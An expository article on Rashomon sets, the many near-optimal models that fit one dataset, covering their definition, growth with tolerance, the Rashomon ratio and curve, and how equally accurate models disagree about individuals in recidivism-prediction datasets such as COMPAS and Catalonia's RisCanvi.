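# The Rashomon set: all the near-optimal models for a dataset, and why it matters to find every one

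## What is a Rashomon set?

In machine learning, a Rashomon set is all the models in a given class that fit a dataset almost as well as the best one. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same event. The subject is fairly new. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) searched the literature systematically and found 80 papers that had it as a central theme.

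The usual setting is prediction. A lender has training data, which are records of past applicants with features (such as income and existing debts) and a label (such as whether the applicant repaid). Someone first chooses a kind of model, such as decision trees of depth at most four, which are flowcharts that ask at most four yes-or-no questions before making a prediction. All the models of that kind make up the hypothesis class. Each model has a training error, the share of training examples it classifies wrongly. A learning algorithm looks for the model with the lowest training error and returns it.

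Training returns one model because minimisation ends once it has found a minimum, and because the lender needs one rule to apply. If the best tree misclassifies 200 of 1,000 applicants and a quite different tree misclassifies 201, the lender never sees the second tree. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) complain that returning only one model leaves practitioners with no practical way to explore the alternatives, some of which may be easier to use or fairer.

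### Breiman and the name

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*. In Breiman's retelling, four people witness an incident in which one person dies, and in court they report the same facts but tell very different stories. He used the term "Rashomon Effect" to mean that a single class of functions often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error rate.

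Breiman's easiest example was linear regression. An analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 subsets of five, and usually many of them give a residual sum of squares, the standard measure of misfit, within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. Together they use 14 different variables. Only the eighth variable appears in more than one equation, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. An analyst who used the best-fitting equation to decide which variables matter would be relying on a difference in fit of 1% or less.

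He had seen the same effect in other kinds of model. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce quite a different decision tree with almost the same test error. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman criticized the habit among statisticians of assuming a form for the process that generated the data, fitting it, and drawing conclusions about nature from the coefficients. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data, find that each passed the standard checks, and reach different conclusions about nature's mechanism. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts this among Breiman's key arguments against such "data models", since the modellers cannot tell which model generated the data. Marx,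 Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, read it as a warning against using one model's explanation to draw conclusions about the underlying process, at least until competing models can be ruled out. Equally good models may also give the same person different predictions, which became a pressing worry later, as lenders and courts adopted such models.

### The definition

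Later authors turned the effect into a set with a precise boundary. In the version of Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, F is the hypothesis class, L(f) is the training error of a model f (or some other measure of loss), and f̂ is a model with the lowest L in the class. For a tolerance θ of zero or more, the Rashomon set is

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }.

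If the best model is wrong on 20% of the training examples and the tolerance θ is 0.01, every model in the class with an error of at most 21% belongs to the Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning (2025)* gives the typical tolerance as a 1–3% drop in accuracy.

Work on decision trees more often states the tolerance as a percentage. Xin and colleagues score a tree by an objective that adds a penalty for size to the training error:

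Obj(t) = training error + λ × number of leaves,

where a leaf is an end point of the flowchart and λ is a small fixed number. The set then holds every tree with Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(best). Take a best tree with four leaves and a training error of 26%, and let λ be 0.01. Its objective is 0.26 + 0.04 = 0.30. With ε = 0.05 the threshold is 1.05 × 0.30 = 0.315. A tree with five leaves gets in if its error is at most 26.5%, while one with three leaves may err on as much as 28.5%, so a smaller tree can be noticeably less accurate and still qualify.

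The two versions are related by θ = ε × Obj(best), which here gives 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. They describe the same set for a single dataset, but the slack from a fixed ε changes across datasets. When the best objective is 0.10, the same 5% allows a slack of only 0.005. The phrase "within 5% of the best" is worth checking wherever it occurs, because it could also mean five added percentage points, which would put the threshold above at 0.35.

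Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure from a reference model chosen in advance instead of from the best model. The reference could be, for example, a flowchart that a hospital's emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is. A reference from inside the class can't beat the best model in the class, so the resulting set always contains the set measured from the best model and is often larger. Semenova and colleagues also define an "anchored" set, whose threshold is a fixed number. The names vary too. Marx and colleagues write of an "ε-level set" of "competing models", and others of a "set of good models".

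### A dataset of 100 points

Marx and colleagues give a small example of a Rashomon set that you can write out by hand. It has two yes-or-no features and 100 training points, 25 for each combination of the features. A point is positive when exactly one of its features is present. The hypothesis class is the set of linear classifiers. Each one starts from a constant c, adds a weight w₁ if feature 1 is present and w₂ if feature 2 is present, and predicts positive when the total is above zero. On a plot of the two features, this amounts to drawing a straight line and calling one side positive.

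| Group (feature 1, feature 2) | Points | True label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent, absent | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
| absent, present | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| present, absent | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| present, present | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |
| Training error | | | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

All the points in a group have the same features, so any classifier must give them the same label. With four groups and two labels there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings, and linear classifiers can produce 14 of them. The correct labelling is one of the two they can't produce. It would require c + w₁ and c + w₂ to be positive, and c and c + w₁ + w₂ to be negative. But each pair adds up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, which can't be both positive and negative. The exact opposite labelling fails for the same reason.

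No line can reach zero error, so the best lines get one group wrong, an error of 25%. There are four ways to do that, shown in columns A to D, and a line exists for each. The Rashomon set therefore has four members even at a tolerance of zero, and we can't use training error to choose between them because it is the same for all four.

Strictly speaking, the four are prediction patterns, or lists of the predictions a model gives on the training examples. Infinitely many slightly different lines produce pattern A. Semenova and colleagues' basic definition counts models that always predict alike as different models, but they also introduce a separate measure that groups them together. The distinction matters for trees as well. Two trees of depth two label all 100 points correctly by splitting on one feature and then the other, and they differ only in which feature comes first. If the hypothesis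 class were trees of depth two, scored on error alone, the set at zero tolerance would contain two models but only one pattern. A Rashomon set therefore depends on both the dataset and the hypothesis class.

### The training set and the population

The definition so far uses data already in hand, but a lender cares about future applicants. Semenova and colleagues also define a "true" Rashomon set, which uses the same inequality but measures error over the whole population the data came from. Nobody can list this set, because nobody knows the population's distribution. A model can be in the training-data set by luck, because it fit accidents of the sample, and a model that narrowly misses that set may be among the best in the population.

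Marx and colleagues point out that a model slightly worse than the best one on the training data may outperform it in deployment, so excluding it over a small difference would be hard to defend. This is a good reason to set the tolerance above zero, and they advise choosing it so that the set is likely to include the model that would perform best in deployment.

How much slack that takes depends on the amount of data. In the course of a proof, Fisher and colleagues show that adding

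2B × √( ln(3/δ) / 2n )

to the tolerance is enough for any given member of the true set to appear in the training-data set with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of training examples, the reference model is fixed in advance, and B is the most by which the losses of the two models can differ on one case, which is 1 for right-or-wrong classification. For 95% probability the formula gives about 0.29 with 100 examples and 0.029 with 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and Fisher and colleagues themselves call the intervals that follow from their bounds impractically wide. Still, with 100 examples a one-point gap in training error is very weak evidence about which of two models is better.

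More data does not always break the tie. If the population consists of the four groups from the table in equal shares, classifiers A to D each have a true error of 25%, so they remain tied at any sample size.

The term "empirical Rashomon set" is used in two ways. Semenova and colleagues, like Fisher and colleagues, use it for the Rashomon set defined on the training data. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning (2026)* uses it for a smaller set, the near-optimal models among those actually trained. That paper deals with neural networks and notes that computing their exact Rashomon set is generally intractable.

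### Ensembles, posteriors and flat minima

Methods such as bagging also produce many models from one dataset, but those models are not a Rashomon set. Bagging draws random samples from the training data, fits a model to each and averages the predictions. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, stress that this resampling lowers the quality of the individual models, while every member of a Rashomon set does nearly as well as possible on the full dataset. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) adds that disagreement between members of a Rashomon set is more likely to reflect real ambiguity in the data, because their differences don't come from deliberately added randomness.

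An ensemble also has a different purpose, to combine its members into one prediction. Breiman suggested averaging over competing models as "one possible fix" for their multiplicity, and one can also average the members of a Rashomon set. Edelhertz and colleagues tried this and found that it could stabilize an unstable classifier, but only where the members' predictions varied enough. If two features carry identical information, two models that differ only in which one they use will make the same predictions, so averaging them doesn't help.

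A Bayesian analysis assigns every model a posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data and prior assumptions. Fan, Pan and McCormick (2026), in *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs*, define a Rashomon set as all models whose log posterior is within ε of the highest. They relate it to Occam's window, a method Madigan and Raftery proposed in 1994 that averages only over models not decisively worse than the most probable one. The cut-off discards the probability of every model below it. For example, setting ε = 1 admits models down to about 37% of the top probability. If ten models have a posterior probability of 2% each and 800 have 0.1% each, the set contains only the ten and leaves out 80% of the total probability. Fan and colleagues conclude that inference from the set alone understates model uncertainty.

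Whether that is a defect depends on what the models are used for. Ganesh and colleagues restrict the study of multiplicity to models good enough that somebody might deploy them. A lender choosing a model doesn't need the 800, but a scientist estimating the effect of a treatment can't ignore them.

The idea of flat minima comes from the study of neural networks. If one plots training loss as height above all possible settings of a model's parameters, a flat minimum is a wide valley floor where small changes to the settings barely alter the loss. Models on that floor perform about equally well, so they belong to one Rashomon set. But Semenova and colleagues point out that a Rashomon set need not be a single connected region and can include models from several separate valleys.

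The 100 points are a small example of this. Any two of the classifiers A to D label exactly two groups differently, and a line that moves gradually from one position to the other has to relabel those groups one at a time. After it relabels the first, it has two groups wrong, an error of 50%, because no line can get every group right. The four classifiers therefore sit on separate plateaus with worse classifiers in between, and a search that explored only the area around A would never find B. Decision trees have no such landscape, because a yes-or-no question can't change by a small amount. The definition of the Rashomon set still applies to trees, since it requires only a class of candidates and a score for each.

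## How fast does the set grow as the tolerance rises?

Linear classifiers can produce 14 labellings of the 100 points from the previous section. Four mislabel one group, six mislabel two and four mislabel three, giving training errors of 25%, 50% and 75%. The Rashomon set therefore grows from four members at a tolerance of zero to 10 at 0.25 and all 14 at 0.50. A tolerance of 0.24 adds no members, because each group has 25 points and the error changes only in steps of 25 percentage points.

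With so few labellings the set soon runs out of room to grow. Richer classes behave very differently.

### When every labelling is possible

Suppose a class can produce every possible labelling of 100 points, as very deep decision trees can if no two points have identical features. The best model then makes no mistakes, and the tolerance is simply an allowance of mistakes. To describe a labelling with exactly i mistakes, it is enough to say which i of the n points are wrong. The number of ways to choose them is the binomial coefficient C(n, i) = n! / (i! (n − i)!). A tolerance of θ allows up to k mistakes, where k is θn rounded down, so the number of prediction patterns in the set is

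C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k).

| Tolerance | Mistakes allowed | Patterns added | Patterns in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 4,950 | 5,051 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 161,700 | 166,751 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 75,287,520 (with exactly 5) | 79,375,496 |

Allowing one mistake multiplies the size of the set by 101, allowing a second multiplies it by another 50, and allowing a third by another 33. The factor keeps shrinking, but it is still about 19 for the fifth mistake. Most members make as many mistakes as the tolerance allows. Of the 166,751 patterns with at most three mistakes, 97% make exactly three.

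The amount of data matters even more than the tolerance. With 1,000 points, a 5% tolerance allows 50 mistakes and the sum is about 10⁸⁵. Semenova and colleagues show that the sum is at most 2^(nH) and at least 2^(nH) / √(8nθ(1 − θ)), where n is the number of data points and H = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ), which is about 0.286 for θ = 0.05. At a fixed tolerance, the number of digits in the sum therefore grows roughly in proportion to n.

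### Linear regression

Least-squares regression has infinitely many models, one for each setting of its coefficients, so its Rashomon set has a volume instead of a count. Let X be the table of features, Y the column of outcomes and ω the list of p coefficients. The loss is the summed squared error, L(ω) = ‖Xω − Y‖². Let ω̂ be the coefficients with the lowest loss, and write any other model as ω̂ + δ. Multiplying out the square gives

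L(ω̂ + δ) = L(ω̂) + 2δᵀXᵀ(Xω̂ − Y) + δᵀXᵀXδ.

The middle term is zero because the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum, so a model belongs to the set exactly when δᵀXᵀXδ ≤ θ.

With one coefficient, the set is an interval. If the squares of the feature's values add up to 100, the coefficient can move by √(θ/100) in either direction, which is 0.1 for θ = 1 and 0.2 for θ = 4. With two coefficients the set is an ellipse, and with p it is an ellipsoid. Its width in every direction grows as √θ, so its volume grows as θ^(p/2). Doubling the tolerance therefore doubles the volume with two coefficients, but multiplies it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with 20. Tripling the tolerance with 20 coefficients multiplies the volume by 3¹⁰ = 59,049. As with the labellings, most of the set lies near its edge. With 20 coefficients, less than 0.1% of the volume lies within half the tolerance.

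Semenova and colleagues derive the exact volume for ridge regression, which adds a penalty of C times the sum of the squared coefficients:

V = [ π^(p/2) θ^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1) ] × ∏ 1/√(σᵢ² + C).

The part in square brackets is the volume of a p-dimensional ball of radius √θ, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The σᵢ are the singular values of X, which measure how widely the data spread in each of p perpendicular directions. The formula agrees with the derivation above because the ellipsoid δᵀAδ ≤ θ has the volume of that ball divided by the square root of the determinant of A. For A = XᵀX + C·I, where I is the identity matrix, the determinant is the product of the terms σᵢ² + C. Setting C = 0 gives ordinary least squares. The tolerance θ applies to the summed squared error, so it becomes nθ if the tolerance is set on the mean squared error instead.

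The outcomes Y don't appear in the formula. They determine the ellipsoid's centre and the loss there, but how steeply the loss rises around the centre depends only on the features. Semenova and colleagues call ridge regression unusual in this respect.

The volume is independent of the outcomes only if θ is a fixed added amount. If the tolerance is a percentage of the best loss, then θ = ε × L(ω̂), which depends on the outcomes. If two datasets have the same 20 features, but the best model for the second leaves twice as much squared error as the best model for the first, the second Rashomon set has 1,024 times the volume at the same percentage tolerance. Semenova and colleagues set the tolerance at 10% of the lowest loss in their regression experiments, so those volumes varied with the outcomes.

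### Counting decision trees

Decision trees can be counted, at least when every question has a yes-or-no answer. Let T(d, p) be the number of different trees of depth at most d that can be built from p features. The smallest tree is a single leaf. Any other tree starts with one of the p features, followed by a tree of depth at most d − 1 on the "yes" side and another on the "no" side. Neither side gains anything by repeating the first question, so each has p − 1 features left. Therefore

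T(d, p) = 1 + p × T(d − 1, p − 1)², with T(0, p) = 1.

The labels on the leaves add no further choices if each leaf predicts the majority label of the training points that reach it. For 20 features and a depth of four, the calculation starts at the bottom of the tree, where 17 features remain:

- T(1, 17) = 1 + 17 × 1² = 18
- T(2, 18) = 1 + 18 × 18² = 5,833
- T(3, 19) = 1 + 19 × 5,833² = 646,453,892
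- T(4, 20) = 1 + 20 × 646,453,892² ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁸

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives the same total and credits it to *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019). Each additional level of depth roughly squares the number of trees, so a depth of five gives about 2.6 × 10³⁸. Halving the number of features has a much smaller effect, since 10 features at depth four still allow about 5.6 × 10¹³ trees.

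The squaring happens because trees branch. Hu and colleagues compare trees with rule lists, which are single chains of "if … then … else if …" rules. With 20 features, there are 210 possible rules that use one or two of them. By their formula, the rule-list search space comparable to that of depth-four trees contains only about 9.2 million lists.

These sizes are for the whole class, so they don't depend on the tolerance. Xin and colleagues enumerated the near-optimal trees exactly, using an algorithm that a later section explains. In the table below, Monk2 is a small benchmark dataset, and COMPAS contains criminal records used to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years.

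| Dataset | Data points | Yes-or-no features | Leaf penalty λ | Tolerance ε | Near-optimal trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2 | 169 | 11 | 0.01 | 10% | about 10⁸ |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 0.005 | 15% | about 10¹² |

We can't tell from the two rows how much of the difference is due to the tolerance, because the data and the penalty also differ. On COMPAS, where the penalty λ is 0.005, an extra leaf counts against a tree as much as 35 misclassified people. On Monk2, where λ is 0.01, it counts as much as only 1.7 misclassified points, so a tree can add leaves that barely improve its accuracy and still be near-optimal. This helps to explain how 169 points can have 100 million near-optimal trees. A count of near-optimal trees is hard to interpret without both the tolerance and the penalty.

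### Models and prediction patterns

Some of those trees are near-duplicates, and the 100 points show how much this can matter. With two features and a depth of at most two, the recursion gives T(2, 2) = 1 + 2 × 2² = 9 trees, few enough to check by hand. We score them on training error alone, and a leaf with equal numbers of positive and negative points predicts negative.

| Tolerance | Trees in the set | Prediction patterns in the set |
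|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 4 |

The two trees that make no mistakes are the pair from the previous section. Four more split a second time on only one side and misclassify one group, but they produce only two different patterns of predictions. The single leaf and the two trees with only one split label every point negative, which is wrong for half of them.

The count also depends on which trees are allowed. Xin and colleagues discard a split if it leads to two leaves with the same prediction. Applying that rule here would remove the two one-question trees and leave seven trees.

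Whether to count trees or prediction patterns depends on the purpose. An applicant who was refused a loan may want to know whether another good model would have approved it. The number of patterns is more useful here, because a thousand trees with identical predictions give the applicant no more information than one. The number of trees matters to someone looking for a tree that is easy to use or that avoids a certain feature, because two trees with the same predictions can use different splits. The 10¹² trees on COMPAS are therefore not in themselves evidence that good models disagree about people. Trees that share a pattern can still disagree about a new applicant, because the pattern covers only the training examples and the applicant may have a combination of features that the data didn't contain.

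In regression, duplication can even make the volume infinite. Semenova and colleagues give the example of a model that includes age in both years and days. An increase in one coefficient can cancel a decrease in the other without changing any prediction, so the coefficients can change without limit unless there is a penalty. Grouping models by their predictions removes this problem.

### A huge number and a tiny share

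A Rashomon set can contain a huge number of models and still be a tiny fraction of its class. The Rashomon ratio is that fraction, which Semenova and colleagues define as the volume of the set divided by the volume of the class or, for a finite class, as the number of near-optimal models divided by the total number of models. It is also the probability that a model drawn at random from the class is near-optimal.

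If we count linear classifiers on the 100 points as patterns, the ratio is 4/14, or 29%, at a tolerance of zero and 100% at a tolerance of 0.50. If every labelling is possible, there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the 166,751 within a tolerance of 0.03 make up about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵ of the total. Raising the tolerance from zero to 0.03 therefore makes the set 166,751 times larger but still leaves out nearly all the possible labellings.

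We can compare the enumerated trees with their classes in the same way. Monk2 has 11 features, which allow only about 11 million trees of depth three or less. Its set of 10⁸ trees must therefore come from a class with a depth of at least four. That class has at least 3.1 × 10¹⁴ members, so at most one tree in three million is near-optimal. For COMPAS, the same argument gives at most one in about 1,500. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) warn in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that the set may exceed 10¹² trees with only ten features and a depth of four, which would be nearly 2% of the class. So the near-optimal share isn't always tiny, particularly when the trees are shallow and there are few features.

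For deep trees, the Rashomon ratio, which is the fraction of all possible models that fall in the Rashomon set, is tiny. Semenova and colleagues estimated it for trees of depth seven on 38 classification datasets, with a tolerance of five percentage points. They sampled 250,000 trees for each split of the data. Drawing trees at random would almost never have found a good one, so they drew trees whose leaves already had the correct labels and then corrected for the resulting bias. Even the larger ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%, and the small ones were 10⁻⁴⁰% or less.

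A full tree of depth seven has 127 splits and 128 leaves. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 10¹⁴⁹ ways to choose the splits and 2¹²⁸ ways to label the leaves, which makes about 3 × 10¹⁸⁷ trees. A share of 10⁻³⁷% would still be about 3 × 10¹⁴⁸ trees.

The labels probably explain much of the tiny percentage. If just one of the 2¹²⁸ labellings were good for each arrangement of questions, the ratio would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁷%, close to the largest ratios that Semenova and colleagues found. The ratio would then mostly reflect the number of ways to label leaves badly. It can't be applied to the 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees counted earlier, whose leaves have no free labels, because the result would be less than one tree. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen model class or highly correlated features can make the ratio look artificially small.

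Semenova and colleagues were interested in the ratio because a large one might mean that some simple model is near-optimal. If 1% of a class is near-optimal, 459 models drawn at random from it have a 99% chance of including at least one near-optimal model. Similarly, if simple models are spread through the larger class roughly like a random sample, and the ratio is large enough, at least one of them is likely to be near-optimal. They acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class by random sampling, and they also prove versions of the result that instead assume that simple models can closely approximate complex ones.

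The experiments partly support the idea. On the datasets with large ratios, five standard algorithms of differing complexity reached training accuracies within about five percentage points of each other. But the algorithms also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios, so similar accuracy doesn't prove that the ratio is large.

### The Rashomon curve

In the same 2019 paper, Semenova and colleagues measured how the ratio changes as the class itself grows. For trees of each depth from one to seven, they plotted the lowest training error on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the Rashomon ratio on the vertical axis. At first, deeper trees lowered the error while the ratio stayed about the same, so the points moved left along a nearly level line. Then the error stopped improving and the ratio fell steeply. The resulting curve looks like the Greek letter Γ, and they named it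 the Rashomon curve.

All 52 datasets tested followed this pattern, fully or in part. Easy datasets showed only the vertical stroke, because even very shallow trees fitted them well. A dataset too hard for every class in the series would show only the horizontal stroke. For the 14 regression datasets, the models were polynomials of degree one to eight, and the plots showed the volume of the set instead of the ratio.

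For trees, the steep drop may come largely from how the ratio is defined. Going from depth six to depth seven raises the number of ways to label the leaves from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹²⁸, so the ratio must fall sharply unless the deeper trees fit much better. The number of near-optimal models can still rise, but more slowly than the total number of models. Once the best error has levelled off, nearly every model that was near-optimal among trees of depth five is still near-optimal among trees of depth six, and many new ones are added.

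Semenova and colleagues proposed choosing the class at the corner of the Γ, which they call the elbow. It is roughly the simplest class that still fits the training data about as well as the largest one. In their experiments, it did at least as well on new data as the more complex classes. One can find it without the ratio by starting with the largest class and moving to simpler ones until the training error jumps.

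### Noise

Semenova and colleagues suggested that adding noise to the training data might enlarge the Rashomon set, but they left the question open. The calculations so far show that the answer depends on how you measure "near-optimal". When every labelling is possible and the score is training error, the set has 166,751 patterns at a tolerance of 0.03, whether the labels are meaningful or random. In regression with a fixed θ, noise in the outcomes doesn't change the set's volume either. With a percentage tolerance, noise enlarges the volume because it raises the best loss, and the same percentage of a higher loss is a larger amount.

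*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) measures error in a way that shows the effect of uncertainty more directly. It starts from the best possible rule, which uses each person's true probability p of a positive outcome to predict whichever outcome is likelier. Any other model flips some of those predictions. Each flip lowers the expected number of correct predictions by |2p − 1|. This is 0.8 for someone with a 90% chance of repaying a loan but only 0.1 for someone with a 55% chance, so flipping the predictions for eight people like the second adds as much expected error as flipping the prediction for the first. A model belongs to the set if its flips lower the expected number of correct predictions by at most εN in total, where N is the number of people.

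If every outcome were certain, each flipped prediction would add one error, and the count would again be the binomial sum. For 1,000 people, a tolerance of 0.005 would allow five flips and about 8 × 10¹² patterns. Dai and colleagues applied their method to German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, using logistic regression to estimate the probabilities. At the same tolerance, they obtained 5 × 10⁶⁵ patterns. At 0.02, the number rose to 6 × 10¹¹⁹, compared with about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ if every outcome were certain. The difference comes from applicants whose outcomes are hard to predict, since flipping their predictions barely reduces expected accuracy.

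For large N, Dai and colleagues prove that the set's size grows like B^N, where the base B rises from 1 towards 2 as the tolerance increases. If the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is about exp(π√(ε/3)) for small tolerances, so quadrupling the tolerance squares the number of patterns.

They also prove that the crowding at the edge happens in general. As N grows, the average member uses up the entire tolerance, provided the tolerance is less than half the average penalty for a flip. They advise companies searching for a fairer model to allow as large a tolerance as they can accept, but to expect accuracy to fall by the full amount.

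These counts are for what Dai and colleagues call the largest possible Rashomon set, which places no restriction on the class of models and so includes patterns that no ordinary training method would produce. Models that people train can look quite different. When Dai and colleagues trained logistic regressions with varied settings and kept those within the tolerance, the models' extra error averaged only about 40% of the tolerance on German Credit. On two larger datasets, with 46,443 and 184,308 records, it averaged about 15% and 2%. Training algorithms are designed to reduce error, so the models they produce are not a random draw from the set.

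## How much can equally good models disagree about the same case?

Marx and colleagues use the term predictive multiplicity when at least one model in the Rashomon set predicts a different label from the baseline model, usually the best one, for at least one training example. A Rashomon set can have several models without predictive multiplicity. For example, the two trees that label all 100 points correctly give the same label to every point.

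### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues define two measures of the conflict. Let f₀ be the baseline model, R(θ) the Rashomon set and x₁, …, xₙ the training examples. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. In both formulas, the maximum runs over all models f in R(θ).

Ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy = max (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

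Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one near-optimal model, even if that model differs from person to person. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if one other near-optimal model replaced the baseline. A single model has to produce all of those changes, so discrepancy can't be larger than ambiguity.

If a defendant's case is ambiguous, the prediction depended on which good model the court happened to use. Marx and colleagues argue that people in this position should have a say in the choice of model and be able to contest the prediction. Discrepancy matters more to the court. If it is 17% and the court assesses 1,000 people, switching to another near-optimal model could reverse about 170 predictions.

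With classifier A as the baseline, B reverses the predictions for the two groups that have feature 1, C for the two groups that have feature 2, and D for the group with both features and the group with neither. Switching from A to any of the others changes 50 of the 100 predictions, so discrepancy is 50%. At least one of B, C and D reverses each prediction, so ambiguity is 100%. Discrepancy is the same whichever of the four is the baseline, because any two of them differ on exactly 50 points, and ambiguity is also 100% in every case.

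Ambiguity and discrepancy can be much further apart. Suppose again that a class can produce every labelling of 100 points, and that the tolerance allows one mistake. The set then contains the perfect labelling and 100 others, each of which gets a different point wrong. Ambiguity is 100%, because every point is reversed in one of these labellings, but discrepancy is only 1%, because none of them reverses more than one point.

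### How accuracy limits disagreement

When there are only two possible labels and two models disagree about someone, exactly one of them is wrong. Each disagreement therefore corresponds to a mistake by one of the two models, and the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their training errors, L(f₀) + L(f). Every model in the Rashomon set has L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + θ, so

discrepancy ≤ 2 × L(f₀) + θ.

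Marx and colleagues prove the same bound using the triangle inequality. The four linear classifiers meet it exactly, since 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%. So does the class that can produce every labelling, where the bound is 2 × 0 + 1% = 1%. In that second example, ambiguity reaches 100% even though the baseline makes no mistakes, so ambiguity has no such limit.

The discrepancy between real models can be well below the bound. On a COMPAS dataset for predicting rearrest for any crime, the best linear classifier had a training error of 32.7%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the bound allows a discrepancy of 66%, but Marx and colleagues measured 17%.

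The difference comes from shared mistakes. Two models agree when both are wrong about someone, so the exact share of disagreements is L(f₀) + L(f) minus twice the share of people both get wrong. The rival model that changed the most predictions had an error of 33.6% and disagreed with the baseline on 16.8% of people. So both models were wrong about (32.7 + 33.6 − 16.8) / 2, or roughly 25%, of people, which is about three-quarters of the baseline's mistakes. The four lines on the 100 points share no mistakes, so they reach the bound.

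### Eight datasets on reoffending

The COMPAS result comes from the study in which Marx and colleagues introduced these measures. They derived eight datasets from three American sources: the COMPAS records, a survey of felony defendants in large urban counties, and a study of prisoners released in 1994. The datasets had between 5,380 and 114,522 examples and 18 to 22 features. Each dataset's task was to predict either failure to appear in court or rearrest for any crime, a violent crime or a drug offence. Marx and colleagues repeated examples of the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common, then trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

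For each dataset, Marx and colleagues looked for a baseline linear classifier with the lowest possible training error, so that a poor fit couldn't cause any disagreement. The baselines misclassified 31–38% of the training examples and did about as well on the test data. The team then computed ambiguity and discrepancy over all linear classifiers within the tolerance, using exact optimisation methods that a later section describes.

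At a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. On the COMPAS data for any rearrest, it was 44%. A pool of models fitted in the ordinary way gave much lower estimates, for reasons the next section explains. Ambiguity varied widely across the datasets even though their baseline errors were all similar, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how many people's predictions depend on the choice of model.

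Marx and colleagues also compared predictions for one person in the COMPAS data. The baseline predicted that this person would be rearrested. Another linear classifier, with the same training error to a tenth of a percentage point, predicted the opposite and differed from the baseline on very few other people. The competing classifier that differed from the baseline on the most people also disagreed with it about this person. On test data not used in training, that classifier's predictions differed from the baseline's for 15.1% of people, nearly as large a share as in the training data.

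On the COMPAS data for violent rearrest, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for Caucasians. African-Americans were about twice as likely to receive a prediction that another near-optimal model would reverse.

Adding a second criterion may not single out one model. On the data for any rearrest, Marx and colleagues tried choosing the model with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other ethnic groups. They found 102 competing models that were also within 1% of the best on this criterion.

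### A risk assessment tool in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. They assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, and counted people as recidivists if they committed a crime within five years of release and went back to prison to serve a sentence for it. They trained new models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% were recidivists.

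Their models were scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 risk factors and compare the total with a threshold. A worse value on any factor was not allowed to lower the score, and the gap in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality had to be close to the smallest the search could find. Ten searches with different random seeds produced 78 models within a tolerance of one percentage point.

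To measure agreement, Singh and Castillo adapted self-consistency from Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. It is the probability that two models drawn at random from a collection give the same prediction for a person. If m of K models predict that someone will reoffend, then m(K − m) of the K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs disagree, so

self-consistency = 1 − 2m(K − m) / (K(K − 1)).

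This is 1 if the models are unanimous and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

Average self-consistency on the test data was 91%. Nearly 70% of people received the same prediction from all 78 models, and most of the others had scores close to the threshold. The points assigned to each factor varied widely across the models, so the models were not near-copies of one another.

The models were more divided about the remaining 30% of people than the overall average suggests. If 70% of people have a self-consistency of 1 and the overall average is 0.91, the rest must average about 0.7, which is what a vote of 64 models to 14 would give.

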